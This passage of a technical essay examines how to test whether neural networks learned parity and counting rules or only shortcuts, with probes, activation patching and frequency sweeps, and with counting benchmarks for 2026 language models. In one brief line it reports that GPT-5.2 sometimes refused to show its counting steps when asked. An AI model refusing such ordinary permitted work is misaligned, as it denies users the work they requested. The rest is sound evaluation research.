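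Unequal weights weaken this argument. Suppose attention gives every zero four times the weight of a one. The average over a 40-bit string with k ones is then k / (k + 4(40 − k)). It rises by 0.007 from 4 ones to 5, by 0.016 from 20 to 21, and by 0.056 from 35 to 36. Such a network would do worse on strings with few ones than on strings with many, which is what Liu and colleagues observed. The improvement after random position shifts favours their explanation but does not exclude this one, because the retrained networks may have weighted the symbols differently.

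Varying the length helps distinguish coarse averages from missing table entries. With equal weights, the averages for neighbouring counts differ by 1/n in a string of length n, so coarse averages should cause more errors on longer strings, even at familiar counts. Missing entries should cause errors only at unfamiliar counts.

*Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* contains a clear case of a numerical fault that grows with length. The task is to report the symbol at a given position k, using one layer of attention. The attention score at a position Δ places away from k exceeds the score at k by

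Δ(2χk² + ℓk + φ) + Δ²(χk + δ),

where χ, ℓ, φ and δ depend on the learned weights. This has to be negative for every Δ other than zero, or attention goes to the wrong symbol. If χ is 0.0001 instead of zero, the term 2χk² is 0.5 at k = 50 but 50 at k = 500. An error too small to matter in training can therefore ruin the answer on longer inputs.

The experiments trained 20 copies of each network on inputs of up to 51 symbols. On inputs ten times that long, accuracy averaged 60% on this task, compared with 83% for majority and 100% for reporting the first symbol. A modified network in which the k² error could not grow with length reached 85%. A rise in accuracy after fixing one suspected term is much better evidence about the cause than the original drop alone.

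On the flip-flop task, the spacing of the writes matters as well as the length of the string. One set of strings can have a single write at increasing distances from the read. Another can keep the last write two instructions before the read and increase the number of older writes. Errors in the first set would mean that the network loses distant writes, while errors in the second would mean that older writes interfere with the latest one.

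### Is counting an algorithm?

Suppose the checks all suggest that a network counts the ones and has reliable table entries only for common counts. Asking whether this network learned an algorithm or memorised its data assumes that it must have done one or the other.

There is a good case for calling the network's method an algorithm. Counting reduces about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit strings to 41 possible counts, and the network counts correctly even on strings it has never seen. With a complete table, the method is right on every string. Using a table doesn't rule out calling it an algorithm, because the step-by-step solution also uses one, though all four entries in that table are common in training.

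Parity is defined for every 40-bit string, so a string with four ones is as valid an input as any other. A rule that gets such strings wrong computes a different function, one that agrees with parity on most training data.

The missing step is also what distinguishes parity from majority and other tasks that can be solved by counting the ones. If training has fixed the answers only for 10 to 30 ones, the other 20 of the 41 possible counts remain open, and parity is one of 2²⁰, or about a million, functions that fit what the network has learned. To single out parity, the network would have to learn that the answer alternates as the count increases, which a table of separate entries doesn't represent.

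This objection is stronger when string length varies. An algorithm is usually a single finite procedure for inputs of every size, but *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* proves that a one-layer counting network of fixed width cannot be exact once the string is long enough. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* finds that transformers learning to track a state share very little of what they learn between sequence lengths, and that their data needs grow much faster with length than those of recurrent networks. A network said to have learned to count may therefore have learned a separate solution for each length.

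Liu and colleagues reconcile the two descriptions by saying that "partially-learned computational shortcuts can be statistical shortcuts". Counting with a complete table is a depth shortcut, but it behaves as a statistical shortcut when the table has only the common entries.

An experimenter can test their account without changing p. The few mistakes on ordinary strings at p = 0.5 should also be concentrated at rare counts, because the same missing entries would cause them. If those mistakes are spread evenly over all counts, the missing entries are not their only cause.

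Part of the disagreement comes from the word "spurious", which researchers often apply to shortcuts. In statistics, a spurious correlation does not reflect a causal relationship. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) reviewed the machine-learning literature, starting from 65 papers, and found that researchers rarely use this definition. Instead, they judge a correlation by whether it is relevant to the task, whether it generalises to new data, whether a person would use it, or whether using it could do harm.

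Whether counting is a shortcut depends on which of these standards we apply. The number of ones determines the parity, so it is relevant and not spurious in the statistical sense, and people use it too. But the learned table fails to generalise. The link between low counts and early positions is a better example of a spurious correlation, because it comes only from how the experimenter drew the strings.

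The network does count ones, as the defenders of counting say, but the critics are right that it has not learned the parity function. A useful report states both the procedure and the range over which it works, for example "the network counts ones and gives the correct parity for about 10 to 30 of them at 40 bits". Readers can use that description to predict what the network will do on a new string, which they can't do from the label "algorithm" or "memorisation".

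### When the sweep is no longer unfamiliar

A pass can be harder to interpret than a failure, and the first thing to check is the training data. Suppose the experimenter draws a new p between 0 and 1 for every training string. The number of ones is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40, because

∫₀¹ C(40, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁴⁰⁻ᵏ dp = 1/41 for every k.

Five million training strings that cover all counts of ones evenly include about 122,000 with exactly four ones, compared with an expected 0.4 at a fixed p = 0.5. A pass after training on any set with such even coverage is no evidence against counting. The sweep over p is also no longer an out-of-distribution test here, because the training range included every value of p.

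Wider training may still be right for someone who only needs correct answers on 40-bit strings, but the sweep can then no longer distinguish the candidate solutions. Even after training at p = 0.5 alone, a pass does not rule out the step-by-step solution, the tree or counting with a periodic function.

### Biases that survive the change of frequency

A network can also pass because the training and test strings share a clue that has nothing to do with bit frequency. Suppose a faulty generator makes strings whose first 39 bits contain an even number of ones 90% of the time. The last bit then matches the parity of the whole string 90% of the time. A network that copies the last bit scores 90% at every p, so it appears to have learned a robust but slightly imperfect parity rule. Its accuracy drops to 50% when the experimenter repairs the generator.

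In *Statistical Bias Leads to Overestimated OOD Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Kirk (2026) studied this kind of problem by planting biases deliberately. He trained sequence-to-sequence transformers, which read a whole input and then write an output, on several artificial algorithmic tasks, varying the strength of the biases and the transformer design. The models relied heavily on the planted correlations, and their scores on tests that contained the biases overstated how well they generalised.

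The corresponding precaution for a frequency sweep is to plant a bias by training one extra network on strings with a known clue. The experimenter then runs the sweep with the clue present, absent and reversed. If the network's score barely changes, the network is not using the clue. If the score changes a lot, a pass on strings with the clue is not evidence that the network learned parity.

### Withholding part of a rule

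A stricter design removes part of the rule from training. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, did this with a cellular automaton like those in the majority experiments. In the main version, each cell's next value was the parity of the cell and its two neighbours. Gray chose one of the eight possible three-bit patterns and gave the network no feedback on any cell where that pattern occurred.

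Predicting from similar training examples gives the wrong answer here. If the missing pattern is 111, the correct output is 1, but the three closest patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0. In total, four of the seven visible patterns give 0. Gray proved that several standard methods based on similarity, including nearest neighbours and decision trees, get the missing case wrong every time.

The network could still learn the missing entry indirectly. It predicted four updates in a row, using each prediction as input to the next, so a wrong value at a hidden cell caused errors in later predictions at cells where the network got feedback. Gray solved the equations directly and confirmed that the visible cells of two successive steps determine all the hidden values, while those of a single step determine none.

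Two-layer transformers often recovered the missing entry, but not reliably. With 50 passes over the data, 8 of 80 runs succeeded. Gray then trained on the patterns that had failed for 220 passes, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. Accuracy on the missing pattern stayed near 0% until accuracy on the visible ones exceeded about 85%. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks were apparently extending the answers of similar patterns to the missing one at that stage.

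A more complicated automaton with 32 patterns, eight of them hidden, shows how much the indirect feedback mattered:

| Training method | Accuracy on hidden patterns | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps, passing on predicted probabilities | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Four steps, rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 | 65.5% | 1 of 10 |
| One step | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |
| Always giving the more common answer | 62.5% | Not applicable |

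In a second experiment, Gray withheld a combination of rules. The network received five whole numbers and had to work out which two operations linked them, apply the second operation to a new number and write out the steps. The seven operations, including XOR, AND and shifting the bits to the left, gave 49 ordered pairs, and Gray withheld one pair at a time. In the four cases he analysed in detail, the network's average accuracy on the withheld pair ranged from 28% to 73%, compared with 0% to 18% for the similarity-based baselines. Without the written intermediate steps, the network's average accuracy ranged from 6% to 33%.

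These results refute the claim that transformers can only extend answers from similar inputs, but they support less than the paper's title suggests. In the first experiment, the training signal determined the missing entry, even though the network never saw that entry's output directly. In the second, each withheld pair was a new combination of familiar operations, and each operation still appeared in the same place in six other pairs.

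An ordinary parity table has no such indirect signal. A counting transformer's wrong answer for four ones does not affect its answers for twenty, so Gray's successes give no reason to expect a counting transformer to fill in the missing counts by itself. A recurrent network, by contrast, has to pass through a count of four to reach five, so feedback at five ones also constrains its state at four.

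The same idea can test a parity network trained at many frequencies. The experimenter removes all feedback wherever the running count is 17, but keeps it at 16 and 18. Both of those counts are even, so a network that extends answers from neighbouring counts should output "even" and score near 0% at 17. A network that updates a running parity, uses a tree or has a correct periodic function should score near 100%. Repeating the experiment with other withheld counts, both odd and even, would guard against a network that outputs one answer more often regardless of the count.

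### Reading a count from activations

A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. If a probe can recover the count from them, the network holds information about the count. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026), transformers tracked the effect of sequences containing a symbol a and its canceling symbol, a⁻¹. Only the difference between the two totals matters for how a and a⁻¹ cancel, but a linear probe (a fitted weighted sum) on the first layer's output could recover both totals almost exactly.

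That probe used the activation at one position, yet recovered totals for the whole sequence up to that point. The study also fitted probes to the current symbol alone, and to activations with shuffled target values, to check that the information came from the network's computation. The main measure in *Inside the Loop* (2026) is the probe's accuracy minus that of a probe trained on shuffled labels. The subtraction matters because a flexible probe can score well by fitting chance patterns in its training data.

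Shuffling doesn't remove every confound. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) points out that a running count correlates with position and with the length of any written steps, so a probe may recover the count from either one. In 40-bit strings at p = 0.5, position alone explains 87% of the variation in the running count, so a probe could score well without finding a count. Testing the probe at one fixed position removes the position cue, and testing it on strings with a different p shows whether it still works when the relationship between count and position changes.

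For the disputed parity network, the most useful probe experiment would compare familiar and unfamiliar counts of ones at position 40. The experimenter needs to fit the count probe on some of the unfamiliar strings too, so that it does not have to extrapolate. If the probe reads a count of four accurately while the network gives the wrong parity, the counting stage has worked and the error is in the last step. If the activations for three, four and five ones overlap, the error occurs earlier.

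Reading the parity from the activations is trickier because a powerful probe can extract the count and compute the parity itself. The experimenter should therefore use a simple probe and test it on counts absent from its training set.

### Replacing activations

Information can be present without affecting the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows this for vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations for individual objects, but replacing those activations did not change the output. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for individual objects changed the output even though a probe could barely read the count from them. By the middle layers, a probe could also read the count from a summary position with around 90% accuracy, but replacing the activation there flipped the prediction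 only in the final layers.

Activation patching tests whether particular activations affect a network's answer. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from one run (the donor) into the other, and checks whether the answer changes to match the donor's. For parity, copying all the activations at the last position from a string with 21 ones into a string with 20 would change the answer from even to odd, but this would happen whether the network stored the number of ones or only its parity.

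A better experiment changes only the part of the activation that represents the count. Changing the count from 20 to 21 should flip the answer, while changing it to 22 should not. The most informative change is from 20 to a count on which the network usually fails. If the patched network makes the same mistake as it does on real strings with that count, the answer depends on the count and the fault lies after the point of the patch. Patching in the activation from a string with the same count but a different arrangement of ones is a good control, since the answer should not change.

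Li and colleagues used patching on language models that they had fine-tuned on a million sequences of 100 rearrangements of objects. They changed the first rearrangement in a sequence and ran the model on the altered version. They then restored the original activations for the first t positions at one layer and measured how far the model's answer moved back towards the original. If a model had learned a tree solution, the number of positions they had to restore should roughly double from layer to layer.

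Some models showed this pattern, and others showed the pattern expected from the mixed method described earlier, which first finds the parity of the rearrangement. Patching and probes indicated the same method for each model. Li and colleagues call these patterns necessary but not sufficient, because a different method could also produce them. Two or three independent kinds of evidence make that less likely but don't rule it out.

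### Linking a mechanism to accuracy on unfamiliar inputs

In the same study, Li and colleagues tested their models at different lengths and recorded the length at which accuracy dropped below 98%. Models with the tree solution generally stayed accurate at longer lengths than models with the mixed method. In the mixed models, the parity of the rearrangement stayed accurate for longer than the full answer did, which suggests that the errors first came from the rest of the calculation.

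Initial training could also influence which method a model learned. Models first trained on parity learned the mixed method, while models first trained on a certain kind of artificial text learned the tree method. But in these later experiments, Li and colleagues identified the method from the accuracy curves early in training instead of repeating the probes and patching. These results therefore can't count as separate evidence that the method determines how well a model generalises.

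The experiments varied sequence length but not the frequency of odd rearrangements. A natural extension would be to vary that frequency at a fixed length. If the mixed models find the parity by counting odd rearrangements, as some of their attention patterns suggest, they should lose accuracy when that count is unusual, but the tree models should not.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether knowing a model's mechanism makes it possible to predict its individual mistakes. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. Earlier research had found where the model represents whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one.

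For each new question, they copied those internal values into the model's runs on several questions it had answered correctly. If the outputs changed as the proposed mechanism required, they predicted that the model's answer to the new question was correct. They compared this method with the model's own confidence and with ordinary probes for correctness, using the AUC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one.

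| Method | Prices, familiar format | Prices, new currency format | Names, familiar language | Names, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence, first words of the answer | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Probe on the last symbol of the question | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Copying the internal values | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The second task was to complete a sentence with the right person's name. On the price task, the ordinary probe was the best of these three methods on familiar questions but nearly useless after the currency format changed. Huang and colleagues tested ten kinds of change in all, and the copying method ranked first on eight of them. It was weaker on tasks whose mechanism they only partly understood, and on one of these the model's confidence did better. The method also requires a known mechanism and several extra runs for every prediction, so it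 does not replace testing a small parity network on all kinds of strings.

### What attention patterns can and cannot show

A head that spreads its attention evenly over a string is only weak evidence of a counting solution, because the network could use the same average to compute majority, or not use it at all. Liu and colleagues found evenly spread heads in networks that had learned the walker task described earlier, as well as heads that picked out the nearest wall. These patterns agreed with their theoretical construction, but the researchers did not claim that the networks used all of it.

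*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) proves that transformers can solve a simple nested-parentheses task with many different attention patterns, including ones with no visible connection to the task. The attention patterns of trained networks also varied widely. Looking at one component at a time is therefore not enough to identify what the whole network does.

Attention patterns can still help predict how a network will treat unfamiliar strings. In the parentheses experiment, Li and colleagues looked for heads that distinguished positions where the closing parentheses so far outnumbered the opening ones from positions where they did not. They identified these heads using only familiar strings, and networks that had them usually rejected the unfamiliar, badly nested strings. When they replaced all attention with equal weights, networks with heads that consistently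 focused on the violations got worse. Networks with heads that switched focus according to the last symbol got better, so those heads had interfered with the nesting rule even though they were a sign of it.

This need not contradict Huang and colleagues' finding that causal features are the most reliable predictors. Huang and colleagues predicted which of one model's answers would be correct, while Li and colleagues predicted which rule each network in a large group would follow. A feature can be common among networks that learn a rule without helping any of them apply it.

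The parentheses experiment also shows why patching and similar interventions should be tested on unfamiliar strings too. Replacing the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. Across networks, the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere. In a parity network, an intervention that has no effect on strings with 20 ones could still have a large effect on strings with four.

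### From an observed pattern to a conclusion

The table assumes a parity network with nearly perfect accuracy at its training frequency.

| Observed pattern | Justified conclusion | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy changes with p, but not after balancing odd and even cases | The baseline changed and the network's skill did not | Repeat the sweep with balanced scoring |
| The same answer to every string at a new p, with an AUC near 1 | The network still separates odd from even, but its cut-off is wrong | Adjust the cut-off at one p and test it at others |
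| Some seeds pass the whole sweep and others fail | This training procedure sometimes produces a general rule | Train more seeds and compare the internals of a pass and a failure |
| Errors depend on the count, whatever the arrangement or position | The answer depends on a count with poor coverage | Add one rare count to training and test its neighbours |
| Errors depend on how far the count is from half the position | Count and position are entangled | Retrain with random position shifts |
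| Errors at familiar counts increase with length | Attention is too imprecise, or the positions are unfamiliar | Cover the positions in training, then vary length and spacing separately |
| A pass after training at p = 0.5 only | A table limited to common counts is very unlikely | Use probes and patching to separate step-by-step, tree and periodic solutions |
| A pass after training at many frequencies | The network is accurate across those frequencies, by an unknown method | Withhold feedback at single counts |
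| Nearly 0% at a withheld count | The network extends the answers of neighbouring counts | Patch the count and see whether the answer follows |
| A probe reads the count, but changing it leaves the answer unchanged | The count is present, with no sign that the answer depends on it there | Repeat the patch at other layers and on unfamiliar strings |

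## Using the test on large language models

An experimenter who trains a small network on 40-bit strings at p = 0.5 knows how often each count of ones occurred in training. That information is missing for a large language model, because the training text runs to trillions of words, developers rarely publish it, and hardly any of it is parity problems. The experimenter can't assume that strings with few ones were rare. Long rows of zeros turn up in tables, code and file listings, while a particular random string with twenty ones has probably never appeared anywhere.

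When Liu and colleagues gave flip-flop problems to language models, they noted that nobody can measure how far such inputs are in-distribution. They also warned that the prompt itself introduces errors. The model has to infer the task from the wording, so a wrong answer may come from misinterpreting the prompt rather than from the rule under test.

### Estimating what was rare

The surest way to make a test frequency rare in training is to fine-tune the model on strings with a different frequency of ones, which requires access to its weights. Anil and colleagues did much the same with LaMDA. This shows what the model learns from the new data, but little about what the released model could already do.

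The alternative is to estimate rarity from public text. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, counted how often each multiplication from 1 × 1 to 99 × 99 occurs in C4, a large public collection of web pages, and compared those counts with the answers of seven open-weight Qwen2.5 models. The rank correlation between frequency and correctness was 0.27 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the largest. Sato interprets this drop as a shift from memorising products to calculating them.

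Part of that fall is unavoidable, because a model that is nearly always right makes few errors for frequency to explain. If a model gets a share q of the answers wrong, the correlation can't exceed about √(3q(1 − q)), the value it would have if all the errors fell on the rarest products. That limit is 0.86 for the smallest model, which got 45% wrong, and 0.21 for the largest, which got 1.4% wrong. As a share of the limit, the correlation fell from 31% to 18%, a much smaller change than the fall in the raw correlation. Common products also tend to be easy, so the correlation mixes familiarity with difficulty. Sato's better evidence is that the larger models' wrong answers were more often off by an exact multiple of ten, as they would be after a slip in long multiplication.

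A cleaner test holds the procedure fixed and varies only how common the text is. Because language models learn by predicting the next word of internet text, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicts that even on tasks with a single right answer, their accuracy will depend on how probable the answer is as a piece of text, and to a lesser degree on how probable the input is. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested this on o1, an OpenAI model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The steps are the same whatever the message is, yet o1's accuracy ranged from 47% on the least probable messages to 92% on the most probable. It also tended to write more on the improbable ones. These figures are for a 2024 model, but the same test would work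 just as well on a current one.

A parity test has only two possible answers, so answer probability can only make a model favor one of them overall. Asking "Is the number of ones even?" half the time and "Is it odd?" the other half exposes such a preference.

### How digits reach the network

A language model reads text as tokens, each of which may hold several characters. Qwen models and early versions of Meta's Llama give each digit its own token, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), while newer Llama models have a token for every number of up to three digits. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports token counts from two Claude models in September 2026. The counts fit a scheme that groups digits in threes from the start of the number, so a 40-digit string becomes thirteen triples and a single last digit.

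Such a model receives a 40-bit string written without spaces as fourteen symbols. At p = 0.5, each of the eight possible triples makes up an eighth of the full groups, but at p = 0.1, the triple 000 makes up 73% of them. Accuracy could therefore change because the network handles some triples better than others. Adding a 0 at the front leaves the parity unchanged but regroups every digit after it. For example, 011010 splits into 011 and 010, while 0011010 splits into 001, 101 and 0.

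Separators between the bits prevent the grouping, but the choice of separator can itself affect accuracy. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), five small Llama and Qwen models had to count repeated tokens. Llama-3B and Qwen-1.5B were always wrong when spaces separated the items and always right when commas did. Merged tokens were not the cause, because the spaced lists were exactly ten tokens long in every model.

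### A workable protocol

The experimenter starts with strings of one length, say 40 bits, and chooses counts of ones in neighbouring pairs, such as 4 and 5, 20 and 21, and 36 and 37. For each count, some strings have their ones spread evenly, some have them in one block, and others have them placed at random. Matched strings should also have the same number of tokens, which is easy to check with the model's tokenizer or its developer's token counter.

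Each string appears in several versions, which use different symbol pairs (0 and 1, or a and b), swap the two symbols, or change the wording of the prompt. The underlying bits are the same in every version, so any difference between the replies must come from the text or from random variation.

It is especially useful to ask a model whether the number of ones in a 40-bit string is even or odd, and then ask the same about the zeros. Both questions have the same answer because the string's length is even. If the model does well on a string's four ones but badly on its 36 zeros, the string's rarity cannot be the whole explanation, since the string is the same in both cases. The likelier cause is the number of items to count.

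This check matters because a language model can get worse at higher counts without any gap in its training data. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* models direct answers to counting questions as a noisy estimate whose error grows in proportion to the count N. The chance that the estimate rounds to the exact count is then 2Φ(1/(2σN)) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the noise at a count of one. With σ = 0.02, a model would be right almost every time at 4 ones, 79% of the time at 20 and 51% at 36. So a model might score well at p = 0.1 only because there are few ones to count.

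The experimenter should run the whole set three times: with direct answers, with written reasoning and with code execution. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) similarly tests twelve models on the same state-tracking tasks with free written reasoning and, separately, with a solver program. The three runs measure different things. A model that writes out its steps can keep a running parity instead of counting, and one that runs a one-line counting program will pass at every frequency without revealing anything about what its network learned.

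A model that writes code can still fail the test, because it first has to copy the string into the program. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked two models to copy a sequence of repeated items into a tool call. Both copied it exactly up to a few hundred items and then began to make mistakes.

The replies need checking because models do not always answer in the requested way. When Dai and Fan turned reasoning off and told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to return only an integer, it wrote out its counting in prose in 400 of 460 replies. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 sometimes skipped the steps or refused to show them when told to count bits one at a time. A reply that just states "13 ones" belongs with the direct answers, whatever the prompt asked for.

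Each prompt also needs to be run several times. Dai and Fan could not control the temperature, the setting that governs how random the output is, on 33 of the 205 models they tested. The one model they fixed at temperature zero for repeated scans was no more consistent than the others. They also found a reseller serving one model under eight Claude names, so it is worth confirming which model is being used.

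### Coin flips and light switches

The earliest versions of these prompts were short stories. Anil and colleagues turned parity into a coin that starts heads up, where "Then Ward flips" stands for a 1 and "Then Valentine doesn't flip" for a 0. They gave the largest LaMDA model, with 128 billion parameters, a few short worked examples that stated the coin's side after every step. Without fine-tuning, the model extended the pattern to 20 steps with accuracy well above guessing. This was striking at the time because LaMDA models fine-tuned to write out the running parity had failed on longer strings.

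In a version that combined such examples with fine-tuning, the error rate per step stayed roughly constant along the scratchpad. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of reversing the recorded side by mistake. The final answer is right whenever the number of mistakes is even, which happens 83% of the time after 20 steps. Accuracy then declines gradually with length, as it does with independent carry errors. If the mistakes happen only at flips, accuracy is higher when flips are rarer.

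The coin story would need a small change before use in a frequency sweep. "Doesn't flip" is longer than "flips", so lowering p lengthens the prompt even when the number of steps stays the same.

Liu and colleagues represented the flip-flop's bit as a light that is on or off. "Alice turns the light on" writes a bit, and "Bob eats a banana" is an instruction to ignore. The model has to complete "The light is turned". They tested three sizes of GPT-2, a Pythia model and GPT-NeoX-20B on 500 sequences at each length, with one short example in the prompt. Models of about 10 billion parameters could do the task but made rare errors, which became more common as the sequences got longer. In May 2023 the group also explained the rules to GPT-4 in ChatGPT. It handled sequences of up to about 400 symbols, but on one of length 1,000 it began to describe ink on white paper.

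These experiments varied length, whereas the transformers the group trained from scratch failed at a fixed length when the mix of instructions changed. The errors look alike, but the results don't show that they have the same cause.

### The longest input without an error

Sato measures a model by its zero-error horizon, the largest size n at which it solves every problem of size n or smaller. For parity, that means testing every bit string of each length in turn. The December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 had a parity horizon of 4 because it wrongly said that 11000 has an odd number of ones. Its horizon was 10 for checking whether parentheses balance and 126 for multiplication, where it gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414.

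A model with a horizon of 4 can still be accurate on most strings. There are 30 strings of up to four bits and 62 of up to five. A model that gets each string right 99% of the time, independently, has a 74% chance of a horizon of at least 4, a 54% chance of at least 5 and a 28% chance of at least 6. Each extra bit doubles the number of strings, so making errors ten times rarer adds only about three bits to the horizon. The measure is therefore good for finding specific failures, but it is a poor guide to how common they are.

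The horizon also depends on the prompt, and for Qwen2.5-14B it ranged from 26 to 43 across five wordings of the multiplication question. The definition assumes that a model always gives its most probable answer, but when Dai and Fan tested GPT-5.2, its interface rejected the temperature setting, so one wrong reply to 11000 may be an occasional slip. Running all 32 five-bit strings repeatedly and sorting the errors by number of ones would show whether there is a pattern.

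### Counting in 2026

Dai and Fan gave models a row of identical letters and asked how many there were, adding one letter at a time. They define a model's counting capacity as the length at which it stops giving the exact count most of the time. The median over all their measurements was 50 and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, Claude Opus 5 reached 179, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 96. Single scans of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, so small gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference.

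Changing only the separator could move the result a long way:

| Model | Commas | Spaces | Section signs (§) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 217 | 349 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning off | 370 | 141 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 189 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 42 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 11 | 17 |

Differences between models accounted for about three quarters of the variation across 16 models and 11 formats. An experimenter who used only one format would usually rank the models correctly but could badly misjudge where each one fails.

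Gemini 3.7 Flash might pass a parity test at lengths where it can no longer count, because a number's last digit determines whether it is odd or even. Past its capacity, the model often gave an answer exactly 100 too low, with the last digit still correct. When Dai and Fan asked for the last digit alone, it was right on 233 of 240 lengths up to 479. They used only odd lengths, but guessing among the five odd digits would be right only 20% of the time.

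Identical letters are also an unusual input. Bit strings are closer to another of their tests, in which six open-weight models had to count one item among others and answer immediately. Accuracy was between 10% and 48%, at counts the models handled easily when all the items were identical.

### State tracking in 2026

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) covers newer models. In its benchmark, StateBench, a model reads a long list of assignments to variables and must give the final values. Each problem comes in matched versions with the same number of variables and the assignments in the same places. In one version, each assignment overwrites a variable with a new value, as in the flip-flop task. In another, each assignment adds a number and keeps the remainder after division by some N; parity is the case N = 2.

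Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash all did well on the overwriting version. On the adding version, they fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Because the two versions were matched, long inputs alone are unlikely to explain the drop.

A model that knows the rule could still show this drop. Only the latest assignment to each variable matters when assignments overwrite, but a single slip can spoil the result when they add, so even a very low error rate per addition would cause wrong answers on most long problems. The frequency test could help show when slips happen if the experimenter keeps the number of lines fixed and varies the share that add zero. Accuracy should stay the same if slips are equally likely on every line, and should rise as changes become rarer if slips happen only when a value changes.

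Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models on parity and three other tasks, with inputs of 2 to 500 items, and let the models write out their reasoning. Accuracy fell roughly exponentially as inputs grew, which is the kind of decline that occasional slips would produce. It fell more slowly in larger models. When the task was adding up a list of numbers, the gap between accuracy and its floor shrank to 37% of its starting size over about 26 numbers for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 364 for the one with 70 billion.

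These studies all changed the size of the input, whereas *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) changed a probability, p, which sets how many pairs of items the prompt lists as equivalent. The model has to decide whether two items must be equivalent given those pairs. With 144 items, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode made errors about 1% of the time at their worst value of p. Across the models in the study, failures on n items clustered near p = 1/n, where the pairs form long, thin chains, and near p = ln n/(n − 1), where the pairs only just connect all the items. For 144 items, those values are 0.7% and 3.5%, so a sweep from 5% to 95%, like the one for parity, would have missed both.

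### From small tasks to reasoning in general

Sato argues that failures on tiny problems matter because larger problems contain them. A multiplication error in the middle of a proof spoils everything after it, and a usually brilliant model can make such an error without warning. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* offers some evidence that ordinary work contains parity-like steps. It examines programs from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, and counts the steps at which changing a variable could alter the final output. In one large group of programs, nearly every step could, as in parity, while in another hardly any could.

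The argument against generalising from the test is that practical work rarely requires a model to keep track of everything without writing it down. GPT-5.2 failed on 11000 but could write fluid-dynamics simulations, as Sato acknowledges. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in counting capacity was zero. But when the task was to track objects that swap places, reasoning let 12 of 13 models follow more swaps, with a median gain of 4.6 times. They suggest that an object's location has a name, which the model can write down and find again, while a note made partway through a row of identical letters has nothing to refer to. Most real tasks include things a note can refer to, and so does a bit string if the model numbers the bits.

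Counting capacity correlated only weakly (0.31) with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. It correlated much more strongly with METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete. Among 24 models, that correlation was 0.74 after controlling for general capability, and it remained statistically significant after correction for the 66 benchmarks that Dai and Fan had screened. However, adding counting capacity to the general capability index did not clearly improve predictions of the time horizon for models from developers left out of the fit. Dai and Fan say they have not shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks.

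The sceptics have the stronger argument about overall ability, because a model's failure on a bit string when it must answer directly is weak evidence about what it can do when it can take notes or run code. Sato's point holds for the narrower case in which a larger task makes the model keep track of something without writing it down. An experimenter can test this case by having the model trace a program in which a flag switches on or off in half of the steps, then another of the same length in which it switches in a tenth of them. If the model's errors on bit strings matter in practice, its tracing errors should depend on the frequency of switches in the same way.
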